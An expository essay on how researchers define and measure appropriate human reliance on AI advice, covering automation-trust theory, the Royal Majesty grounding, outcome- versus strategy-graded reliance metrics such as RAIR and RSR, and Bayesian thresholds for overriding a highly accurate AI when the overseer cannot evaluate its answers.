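# Appropriate reliance on AI when people cannot evaluate its answers

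## What appropriate reliance means and where the idea comes from

Appropriate reliance, a goal in research on how people work with artificial intelligence, means following an AI's advice when one should and declining it otherwise. Researchers disagree about when people should follow it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, starts from the most common definition, in which users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Others judge reliance by what one could have expected of the AI beforehand, so following a usually excellent system counts as appropriate even when it errs. The goal comes from older studies of autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. It matters in practice because laws and company policies rely on people to catch AI errors when they accept, reject or grade outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out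 of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override or disregard what a system produces.

Suppose a mathematician has to review an AI's answer to a problem in algebraic geometry, but she works in a different branch of mathematics. The problem has one definite answer, which a specialist would need several days to find, and she has no answer key. Some steps of the AI's reasoning look sound to her, and others she cannot follow. Telling her to accept the answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong would not help, because she lacks discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

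Reviewers can now expect such questions in ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems whose hardest part is Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported on 12 September 2026, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had managed and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The people who wrote the problems knew the answers, so this does not show that Astra is better than they are. But most other people grading its answers without the key would be in the position of the mathematician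 above.

### Misuse and disuse

The vocabulary dates from the 1990s, when Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed research on how people use automated equipment and distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how that affects operators' performance.

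Disuse often has a good reason. Parasuraman and Riley trace much of it to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the danger is. If a hazard is present in one check out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every hazard but also sounds in 1% of safe checks will give about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who has sat through those ten will be slow to react to the next alarm. In other cases, workers' reasons had less to do with errors. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

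The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-documented case of misuse. On 10 June 1995 the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS receiver's antenna cable had separated, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading alone. The NTSB found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first in its statement of the probable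 cause.

### Matching trust to what the machine can do

Lee and See (2004) developed this vocabulary into a theory in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They treat reliance as behaviour, and trust as only one of its causes. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes too long, or because she is more confident in herself.

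Trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do, and Lee and See describe this match with three terms. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the automation's capability. Trust above capability leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a controller handles 95% of situations well in calm conditions and 60% in rough ones, but the operator's trust barely changes between the two, her trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right on average. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. Functional specificity means trusting one mode or sub-system more than another, and temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen.

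Trust can have one of these properties without the others. Someone who knows that a system is right nine times in ten, and trusts it exactly that much, is well calibrated, but she still cannot tell which answers are wrong. To accept every correct answer and reject every incorrect one, she would need the highest possible resolution and temporal specificity, with her trust rising or falling on each answer. Lee and See asked for something weaker, because they wrote about capability, which is a tendency to succeed under given conditions, and they allowed that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad.

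How does an operator come to have the right amount of trust? Mostly by watching. In experiments that Lee and See review, trust fell after a fault and recovered after a repair, in both cases gradually, and a first-order differential equation described the change well. The simplest equation of that kind is

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

where T is trust, P is the performance the operator observes, and τ is a time constant. After a sudden fault, trust moves towards the new, lower P along an exponential curve, fastest at the start, and a small τ means that it catches up quickly. A time-series model of this type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Trust could also be quite specific: when one automatic controller failed, operators did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

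In the equation, trust depends on P, which is what the operator sees. If she cannot see any sign of a fault, P and her trust stay the same, however bad the machine has become. In the settings that Lee and See drew on, operators could usually see signs of a fault. In one simulated plant, participants could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, and a fault in the controller visibly affected how the plant ran. A false alarm also becomes apparent when the danger does not appear. But an operator who has gone back to manual control can no longer see how the controller would have performed. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust does not fully recover when a machine improves.

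The officers of the Royal Majesty could have found out that their GPS position was wrong. The bridge had a second position receiver that used Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, and the NTSB expected it to be reasonably accurate in those waters. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that one watch officer testified he considered Loran a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer took no action. After the grounding, a plot from the Loran data gave the ship's true position, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*.

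So the classic failures were largely failures of attention. The monitoring experiments support this. People whose only task was to watch the automation detected almost all of its failures, while people with other tasks missed many more, and experienced pilots did no better. Problems of attention have remedies. In one flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved participants' detection of later failures. But the mathematician with the geometry problem may already be paying full attention. She has no equivalent of the second receiver to check, and if she accepts a wrong answer, she may never find out.

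### The standard experiment

Research on AI advice kept the goal and moved it into a more controlled setting, which psychologists know as the judge-advisor system. The person is the judge and the AI is the advisor. A typical trial runs as follows:

1. The participant sees a question and gives her own answer.
2. She sees the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation or a confidence score.
3. She gives a final answer, either keeping her own or changing it.
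4. The experimenters compare her first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer with an answer key.

The first step is needed because a participant who ends up agreeing with the AI may have followed it or may have thought the same from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty used this sequential design, 20 recruited novices in the subject, and seven used a simulated AI.

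Once the key is in hand, every trial falls into one of four boxes.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice is correct | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| AI's advice is incorrect | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting advice one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice one should have accepted. These concepts come from misuse and disuse, which applied to a machine or a mode rather than a single answer. Passi and colleagues describe a measure based on the share of correct outputs a user agrees with and the share of incorrect outputs she disagrees with. A perfect score requires 100% on both, which they concede is difficult to achieve in practice.

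In an invented example, an AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a participant accepts 72 of the 80 correct answers and 15 of the 20 incorrect ones. Her under-reliance rate is 10% and her over-reliance rate is 75%. She finishes with at most 77 correct answers, counting the 72 she accepted and the 5 questions where she rejected the AI's incorrect answer, if her own answers to those were right. Someone who accepted everything would finish with 80, but the experimenters would record over-reliance on all 20 errors. Raees and Papangelis accept this consequence, writing that a person who goes along with an accurate system may perform better but is merely complying, and that her reliance is not appropriate.

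The design also depends on the participant starting with an answer of her own that is worth comparing with the AI's. Novices can often give one on the tasks experimenters set, but on the geometry problem the mathematician would have to guess or leave the first answer blank.

### Ground truth, and the person and AI as a team

All this scoring depends on ground truth, the answer that the experimenters treat as correct. Passi and colleagues observe that most if not all studies assume that this answer exists and is known in advance, and that each output is either fully right or fully wrong. Both assumptions are harder to make about generative AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that its users must evaluate long text or code that often has no single correct answer.

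Even when a question has a single correct answer, the people who write the answer key sometimes make mistakes. Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem for correctness, but Epoch AI at first estimated, from second reviews of a random subsample, that about 1 problem in 20 had errors requiring correction. Its update of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, after a review that Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, describes as AI-assisted. Some of these errors may not have been wrong answers in the key. But when the key is wrong, a study puts participants in the wrong boxes of the table, recording someone who accepts a correct answer as over-reliant.

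Some new tests have no answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) presents 68 problems that were all still unsolved in August 2026. They are stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, because checking proofs in ordinary prose is extremely laborious.

Reliance can also be assessed by how well the person and the AI perform together, rather than by individual decisions. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either would alone. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it, whether or not the pair outperforms the AI. If a doctor alone diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, the AI alone 85% and the two together 80%, this is augmentation but not complementarity, and the patients would have done better with the AI's diagnosis alone. Passi and colleagues recommend complementarity as the more practical test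 of appropriate reliance because it is easier to assess than the four boxes. Assessing it still requires knowing the correct answers, and the standard gets harder to meet as the AI improves, since the person must add something to answers that are already better than their own.

AI safety researchers take a different approach, called scalable oversight. They develop methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. In one such method, a second AI criticizes the first one's answer, so that the overseer can examine a specific alleged flaw instead of a whole solution. The mathematician, for example, might be able to check one disputed lemma even though she could not have solved the problem.

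## Two ways to grade reliance: by outcome and by expected performance

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, gave separate names to two ideas that researchers often treated as one under the term "appropriate reliance". Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct, and strategy-graded reliance by whether one could expect the AI to do better than the person. The difference matters most when the AI is much better than the person, because accepting all its answers may then be the person's best strategy.

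### Measuring reliance by outcome

Many studies now use a pair of outcome-graded measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed. They count only the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was correct, but not both. These cases give two shares:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with the person first wrong and the AI right in which she switches to the AI's answer.
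- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with the person first right and the AI wrong in which she keeps her own answer.

Schemmer and colleagues call a score of 1 on both measures optimal, though they expect it to remain a theoretical goal.

Take 100 yes-or-no questions, with numbers made up for illustration. The AI answers 90 of them correctly and the person 60, and their errors are independent, so she is right 60% of the time whether or not the AI is. Both are then right on 54 questions, only the AI on 36, only the person on 6, and neither on 4. If she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, she finishes with this many correct answers:

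54 + 36 × RAIR + 6 × RSR

| What she does when the AI disagrees with her | RAIR | RSR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Accepts the advice at random half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Discriminates somewhat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 89.4 |
| Always accepts the advice | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Discriminates perfectly | 1 | 1 | 96 |

The person who discriminates somewhat does quite well by most standards, but she would have done slightly better by accepting all of the AI's advice. She rejects half of the AI's errors on the 6 questions that only she had right, which saves 3 correct answers. She also rejects a tenth of the correct advice on the 36 questions where she needed it, which loses 3.6.

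Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition for a person and an AI to do better together than the AI alone:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

Here IA is the number of cases in which only the person was right at first, and CA is the number in which only the AI was right. In the example, CA is six times IA. Even if she caught all 6 of the errors she could catch, she would have to accept more than five-sixths of the correct advice to do better than always following the AI. When errors are independent, the ratio of CA to IA equals the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's, here 9 divided by 1.5. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would be 66.

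Now suppose she cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice, so she accepts both at the same rate, q. Her RAIR is then q and her RSR is 1 − q, which add up to 1 whatever q is. She gets 60 + 30q answers correct, so she does best by accepting all the advice.

Neither measure is therefore informative without the other, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment illustrates. They asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In the group that saw the advice without an explanation, RSR was 71.87% and RAIR was 29.59%, which add up to 1.01. Participants kept their own answer in about 72% of the cases where the AI was wrong and about 70% of the cases where it was right, roughly what one would see if they could not tell the difference. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless took the high RSR as a sign that participants could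 recognize wrong advice. In another group, which saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted, RAIR was higher (38.87%) and RSR was about the same (69.45%), for a sum of 1.08. These participants seem to have been somewhat able to tell right advice from wrong, although the difference in RAIR between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

### Discrimination and willingness to accept

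Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It separates a person's ability to discriminate between the two from her general willingness to accept something as a signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to AI advice. The hit rate is how often people follow correct advice, and the false alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice. The resulting formula for accuracy matches the one above, with RAIR as the hit rate and 1 − RSR as the false alarm rate. Two people who discriminate equally well can have very different rates because one demands more evidence before rejecting the AI's answer.

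*Beyond AI advice* recommends a neutral bias when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. In the 100 questions they are far from equal, so she should lean heavily towards accepting the AI's answers. In the standard version of the theory, which uses two normal distributions with equal spread, the person with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.5 could keep the same ability to discriminate and move her threshold until she had a RAIR of about 0.98 and an RSR of about 0.22. She would then get 90.6 answers right, which is more than before and a little more than the AI alone. But she would also accept 78% of the AI errors she could have corrected, up from 50%, so her over-reliance as measured by outcome would be much worse.

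*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and on agreement with the AI do not reveal whether an interface has changed how much evidence people demand. Two interfaces may lead to equal accuracy but different patterns of error. Expertise in the subject did not protect people from such a change.

### Fok and Weld's objections

Fok and Weld object to grading by outcome for two reasons. First, nobody can know whether reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was "inappropriate" to see the best doctor in the world if one then has an unlucky outcome. Second, outcome grading can treat identical cases differently. Suppose two loan applications have exactly the same features, and the AI predicts that neither applicant will default. If one applicant repays and the other defaults, outcome grading counts following the AI as appropriate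 for the first application and inappropriate for the second.

I̵t would be too quick to conclude that outcome grading is useless.

  

An experimenter with the answer key can fairly ask afterwards how often participants caught the AI's errors. But the objection about timing applies when the outcome-graded definition is used to advise someone or to judge how well she did her job. The loan example also applies where chance plays no part, as in mathematics, because a reviewer may face two proofs, one sound and one flawed, that look equally convincing to her.

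Fok and Weld also imagine a task on which the person has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of the answer, it seems clear that she should follow the AI. Outcome grading would still count her reliance as inappropriate whenever the AI was wrong. If their errors are independent, she would be right and the AI wrong in 0.6 cases out of 100,000, and the reverse would happen in about 40,000. Researchers would need around ten million cases to collect 60 on which to measure her RSR, and her RSR would have almost no effect on how many answers she got right.

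People with perfect outcome-graded reliance can also differ widely in accuracy. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, two people sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both can always tell whether the AI is correct, so they accept its right answers and replace its wrong ones with their own. Avery's accuracy is then 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake's is 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Blake's reliance is still graded as perfect because rejecting a wrong answer counts as appropriate even when Blake replaces it with another wrong answer.

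### What the expectation can rest on

Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when one would expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. Fok and Weld consider this the better goal. What one should expect depends on what one knows, and they list four possibilities:

- Past performance: the AI has been right more often than the person, so she defers to it without looking at the details of the case.
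- Past performance and the features of the case: a camera's automatic exposure usually works well but can fail in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there.
- Past performance and the AI's recommendation: if an AI rarely gives false positives, a person can accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones.
- Past performance and the AI's explanation: Fok and Weld argue that this rarely adds anything unless the explanation lets the person verify the answer.

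Past performance alone cannot produce complementarity. It gives one accuracy figure for the AI and one for the person, and these figures are the same for every question. Someone who reasons only from them will either always defer or never defer, so she will get either 90 of the 100 questions right, as the AI does, or 60, as she would alone. The two averages cannot help her find the 6 questions that only she gets right.

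Knowing something about the case can be enough for a person to rely on an AI well, even if she cannot judge its answer. Suppose 90 of 100 cases are ordinary and 10 are unusual. The AI is right on 95% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the unusual ones, while the person is right on 60% of both. The AI alone would get 89.5 cases right on average. If she follows it on the ordinary cases and uses her own answers on the unusual ones, they would get 91.5 right. She would still accept every error the AI makes on the ordinary cases, so her score would be far from perfect if she were graded by outcome.

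Schemmer and colleagues agree with part of this. They write that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow the AI when it performs better on average than they do, and never when it performs worse. They recommend judging case by case only where the errors have a pattern that a person might notice. So the disagreement is mostly about how often people can notice such patterns, which experiments can test.

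Strategy grading is difficult because the grader must decide whose expectation counts and over which cases. In the hotel review experiment, the AI was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants' first answers were right about 55% of the time. They should have followed the AI every time if its general accuracy is the standard, but on those 16 reviews they were slightly better off keeping their own answers, as they mostly did. They could not have worked out either of the AI's accuracy figures, because the experimenters told them nothing specific about its performance and gave them no feedback during the main task. Fok and Weld acknowledge that if people misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI, a strategy based on that comparison may lower the team's performance.

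### Reliance and the quality of decisions

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that researchers should measure how people rely on an AI separately from how good their decisions are. In their model, a person sees the AI's recommendation from the start and chooses between only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. They distinguish the quantity of reliance, which is the share of recommendations the person accepts, from its quality, which is how well the person chooses which ones to accept.

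They illustrate this with a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time. At first, people accept half of its recommendations at random and get half of their decisions right. With one type of explanation, they accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, and their accuracy rises to 60%. With another type, they accept 90%, and their accuracy also rises to 60%, even though every recommendation they reject is correct. The two explanations look equally effective if a study reports only accuracy, but the first makes people much better at choosing which recommendations to accept, while the second only makes them accept more. In both cases, people would have reached 70% accuracy by accepting everything.

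Reporting only how often people accept the AI's recommendations would also be misleading, because people with the same acceptance rate can differ widely in accuracy. If people accept 70% of this AI's recommendations, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. And if they accept too few, they cannot be more accurate than the AI, however well they choose which recommendations to override. For example, if an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, someone who accepts fewer than 80 of its recommendations overrides more than 20. At most 10 of those overrides can be right, so more than 10 must be wrong.

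Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people who cannot tell correct from incorrect recommendations have an expected accuracy no higher than the AI's. If a is the AI's accuracy and A is the share of recommendations they accept, it is

A × a + (1 − A) × (1 − a)

With a 90% accurate AI, this is 10% when they reject every recommendation and 90% when they accept every one. The lower end was 60% in the earlier example because a person who rejected a recommendation kept her own first answer, whereas here rejecting a recommendation means choosing its opposite.

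Schoeffer and colleagues also re-analysed data from an experiment on explanations by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021). Participants in one condition accepted about 86% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 67% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 10.0% of all cases and incorrect advice in 4.1%, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. They would have scored higher if they had never overridden the AI, and their accuracy was close to what the formula predicts for people who override at random.

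Small experiments can be misleading in the other direction. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 decisions, someone who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of beating it, so a single case of apparent complementarity may be luck. They also point out that accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they suggest using a weighted score when accepting a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

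### Which definition studies use

Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take what they call the traditional view, which scores over-reliance and under-reliance from the AI's advice and the person's final decision. Another ten take the appropriateness view, based on RAIR and RSR. The remaining two take the dominance view, which asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person's decision. The three views can give different labels to the same behaviour:

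| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

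Measured over-reliance depends on the formula. Someone who always accepts the AI's advice on the 100 questions accepts all 10 of its errors, so her over-reliance in the traditional view is 100%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the number of correct first answers she abandoned by the number of times her first answer differed from the AI's. By that formula, her over-reliance is 6 out of 42, or 14%.

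RAIR and RSR date only from 2023, and researchers are still adopting them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, uses them to study how bias in an AI affects appropriate reliance. Decision accuracy is the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 studies. The review leaves out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so its counts may not reflect the wider field.

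All three views grade by outcome, since each depends on whether the AI's advice was correct in the case at hand. None compares the expected performance of the AI and the person. Raees and Papangelis come closer to grading by expected performance when they recommend that future work measure whether people rely on an AI that outperforms them and on themselves otherwise.

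## How the goal breaks down when the overseer cannot judge the answer

Whether one grades reliance by outcome or by expected performance, the overseer is supposed to respond to how good the AI's advice is. The mathematician with the geometry problem has trouble doing so, and one can state her difficulty as an argument with three premises:

1. Reliance is appropriate only if it tracks whether the advice is correct, or is likely to be.
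2. To track this, the overseer needs a signal she can read, meaning something she can observe that appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones, or the reverse.
3. An overseer who cannot evaluate the task has no such signal for the single case.

If all three premises hold, telling her to accept good answers and reject bad ones gives her no guidance. But each premise faces a serious objection.

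One possible objection to the first premise is that many requests have no correct answer to track. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also ask language models for career and relationship advice. They propose judging reliance in such cases by whether the user got the outcome she wanted, if necessary days or weeks later. This works when the user can tell whether she got it. The mathematician wants a correct answer and cannot judge whether she has one, so asking her whether she achieved her goal does not help.

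The second premise doesn't seem to account for track records. If the AI has a better record than she does, she can follow it without judging this particular answer. Her reliance would then depend on how reliable the AI is on a class of problems, which a later section discusses.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because someone who could not have produced an answer may still be able to check it, as with a path drawn through a maze. She may also know something the AI does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examined emergency-room doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A common risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. To test whether the doctors still knew something the score missed, the researchers paired patients whose inputs to the score were nearly identical and repeatedly swapped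 the doctors' decisions within pairs at random. If the doctors had used only those inputs, their real decisions should have matched the patients' actual needs about as well as the swapped ones did. The real decisions matched better, which is strong evidence that the doctors had information the score lacked.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) likewise argues that using human judgement selectively can often improve predictions, even where people are no better than the algorithm on average. This objection is strong in medicine, where a doctor has talked to the patient and the score uses only nine inputs. It is weaker for the mathematician, who has only the AI's text and a problem that the AI has also read.

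### Measuring what the overseer can add

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to measure how much such signals are worth. They wanted a formal version of strategy-graded reliance. In their set-up, a person and an AI each give an answer, and a decision-maker, who may be the same person, sees both and picks one. They define four quantities:

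- The reliance level is the probability that the decision-maker takes the AI's answer when the two answers differ.
- The rational baseline, R∅, is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who perceives all the information perfectly, knows how it relates to the truth, and picks the answer with the better prospects in each case.
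- The value of complementation, Δ = R − R∅, is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

The appropriate reliance level is the ideal decision-maker's. Anyone above it over-relies, and anyone below it under-relies.

A real person with score B may fall short of R because she accepts the AI's answers too often or too rarely, or because she accepts them in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues calculate Rᵐ, the best score possible for someone with her reliance level. They then define

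reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 90 and the person on 60. They disagree on 42 questions, where the AI is right on 36 and she is right on 6. Always following the AI gives 90 correct answers, so that is the baseline. If she sometimes notices a warning sign, such as the AI applying a theorem without checking its conditions, she may be able to do better. Among the 42 disagreements, the sign appears in 4 of the AI's 6 wrong answers and 3 of its 36 right ones. An ideal decision-maker with only this sign to go on would override those 7 answers and get 91 right, so Δ is 1.

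| What the overseer does when they disagree | Reliance level | Correct answers (B) | Best possible at that level (Rᵐ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the 7 answers with the warning sign | 83% | 91 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 90 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Overrides 7 answers at random | 83% | 85 | 91 | 0 | 6 |
| Overrides 14 answers at random | 67% | 80 | 84.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 |

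The overseer who overrides 7 answers at random has exactly the appropriate level of reliance, yet she loses six times as much as she could have gained. If she accepts every answer, she over-relies by this definition but loses only one question.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to existing experiments. In one, Bansal and others had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants on multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants with the AI did better than either alone but fell well short of the benchmark. They accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, and Bansal and others had attributed the lack of benefit from explanations to this. But correcting the acceptance rate would have improved their results very little, because nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss.

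In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was consistently better than the participants, so the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from having people's answers as well as the AI's. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. As AI improves, there will be more tasks where people's answers add little to the AI's.

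### When overriding the AI pays

How strong must a warning sign be before the overseer should act on it? When she and the AI disagree, the odds are 36 to 6, or 6 to 1, that the AI is right. By Bayes' rule, a warning sign divides these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier it is to appear when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Overriding therefore pays only if

P(warning | AI wrong) / P(warning | AI right) > 6

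where both probabilities refer to questions on which the two disagree. The threshold is the ratio of odds from the previous section, 9/1.5. The unchecked theorem has a ratio of 8, so it just qualifies.

A sign can be quite informative and still not justify overriding the AI. Suppose another sign appears in 5 of the 6 wrong answers she could correct and in 6 of the 36 right ones. Most people would call that good discrimination, since the sign catches 83% of the errors and raises a false alarm on only 17% of the correct answers. But the ratio of those rates is only 5. If she overrode the AI whenever she saw the sign, she would correct 5 answers, spoil 6, and finish with 89, so she should accept the answer even when the sign is present.

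With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 66, and both signs fall far short of it. In the signal detection model from the previous section, suspicion can have any strength, so some suspicions pass even this threshold, but they are very rare. The person in that model who discriminated somewhat could beat the 90% accurate AI by 0.6 correct answers per 100 if she acted only on her strongest suspicions. With the same ability and a 99% accurate AI, her best possible gain would be less than one correct answer per 100,000, so Δ would still be positive but too small for any overseer to notice.

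These thresholds assume both mistakes are equally harmful. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general formula, which multiplies the odds by a ratio of payoffs. For example, the AI might rate a bridge safe when the overseer thinks it is unsafe. If wrongly accepting the AI's answer is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, then with the same odds of 6 to 1 the threshold drops to 0.6, and she should close the bridge without waiting for further warning signs. High stakes can therefore justify overriding an AI that is usually right, but she would be acting on the stakes and her own first opinion without having judged the AI's answer.

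In practice, people's doubts seem to be fairly weak signals that the AI is wrong. The ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* contain more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. Rejecting advice would therefore improve accuracy only if people were more than about 1.6 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. They rejected wrong advice 80% of the time and correct advice 66% of the time, a ratio of only 1.2. Per 100 cases, they rejected about 14 correct pieces of advice and 10 wrong ones, so on average they would have done better to accept everything. These averages hide differences between tasks, and a person's strongest doubts may be more informative than whether they accept or reject the advice. But the AI was right only 77% of the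 time in these datasets. With a more accurate AI, the threshold would be higher and the same doubts would fall much further short of it.

A second person who has not seen the AI's answer gives a somewhat better signal. *Beyond AI advice* tested a rule under which this second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. The second person went against the AI in 47% of the cases where it was wrong and 29% of those where it was right, a ratio of 1.6. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But it depends on people being able to solve the problem themselves. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, the rule sometimes did worse than advice with an explanation.

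*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a more worrying result for questions on which the AI had low confidence. Of 122 such questions, the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. People who saw the AI's two most likely answers became considerably more accurate on the 46 but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76, and they adopted incorrect AI answers more often than not. Low confidence identified a group of questions that the AI often got wrong, but people could not reliably recognize the wrong answers within that group, where their judgement mattered most.

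### Errors that overlap

The thresholds of 6 and 66 also assume that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. Keep the AI at 90 correct answers out of 100 and the person at 60, and let k be the number of questions that only she gets right. The AI alone is then right on 30 + k, so the threshold is

(30 + k)/k

Dropping the independence assumption can make her position much worse but only a little better. With independence, k is 6. If she tends to find the same questions hard as the AI does, k might be 2, and the threshold rises to 16. If she never gets a question right that the AI gets wrong, k is zero and overriding never helps. At best, she is right on all 10 of the AI's errors, and the threshold falls only to 4. For the AI that is right 99% of the time, the lowest possible threshold is 40.

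Agreement between a person and an AI is also less reassuring when both rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that she has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag her and their judgements are independent, the chance is 83.1%. But if both are responding only to the same mark on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance remains 6.5%.

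Amin and colleagues use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating such judgements as independent. In their model, this mistake can make a person's decisions worse with AI advice than without it. They also find that if the AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, letting the AI decide alone eventually gives the best results.

### Whose signals count

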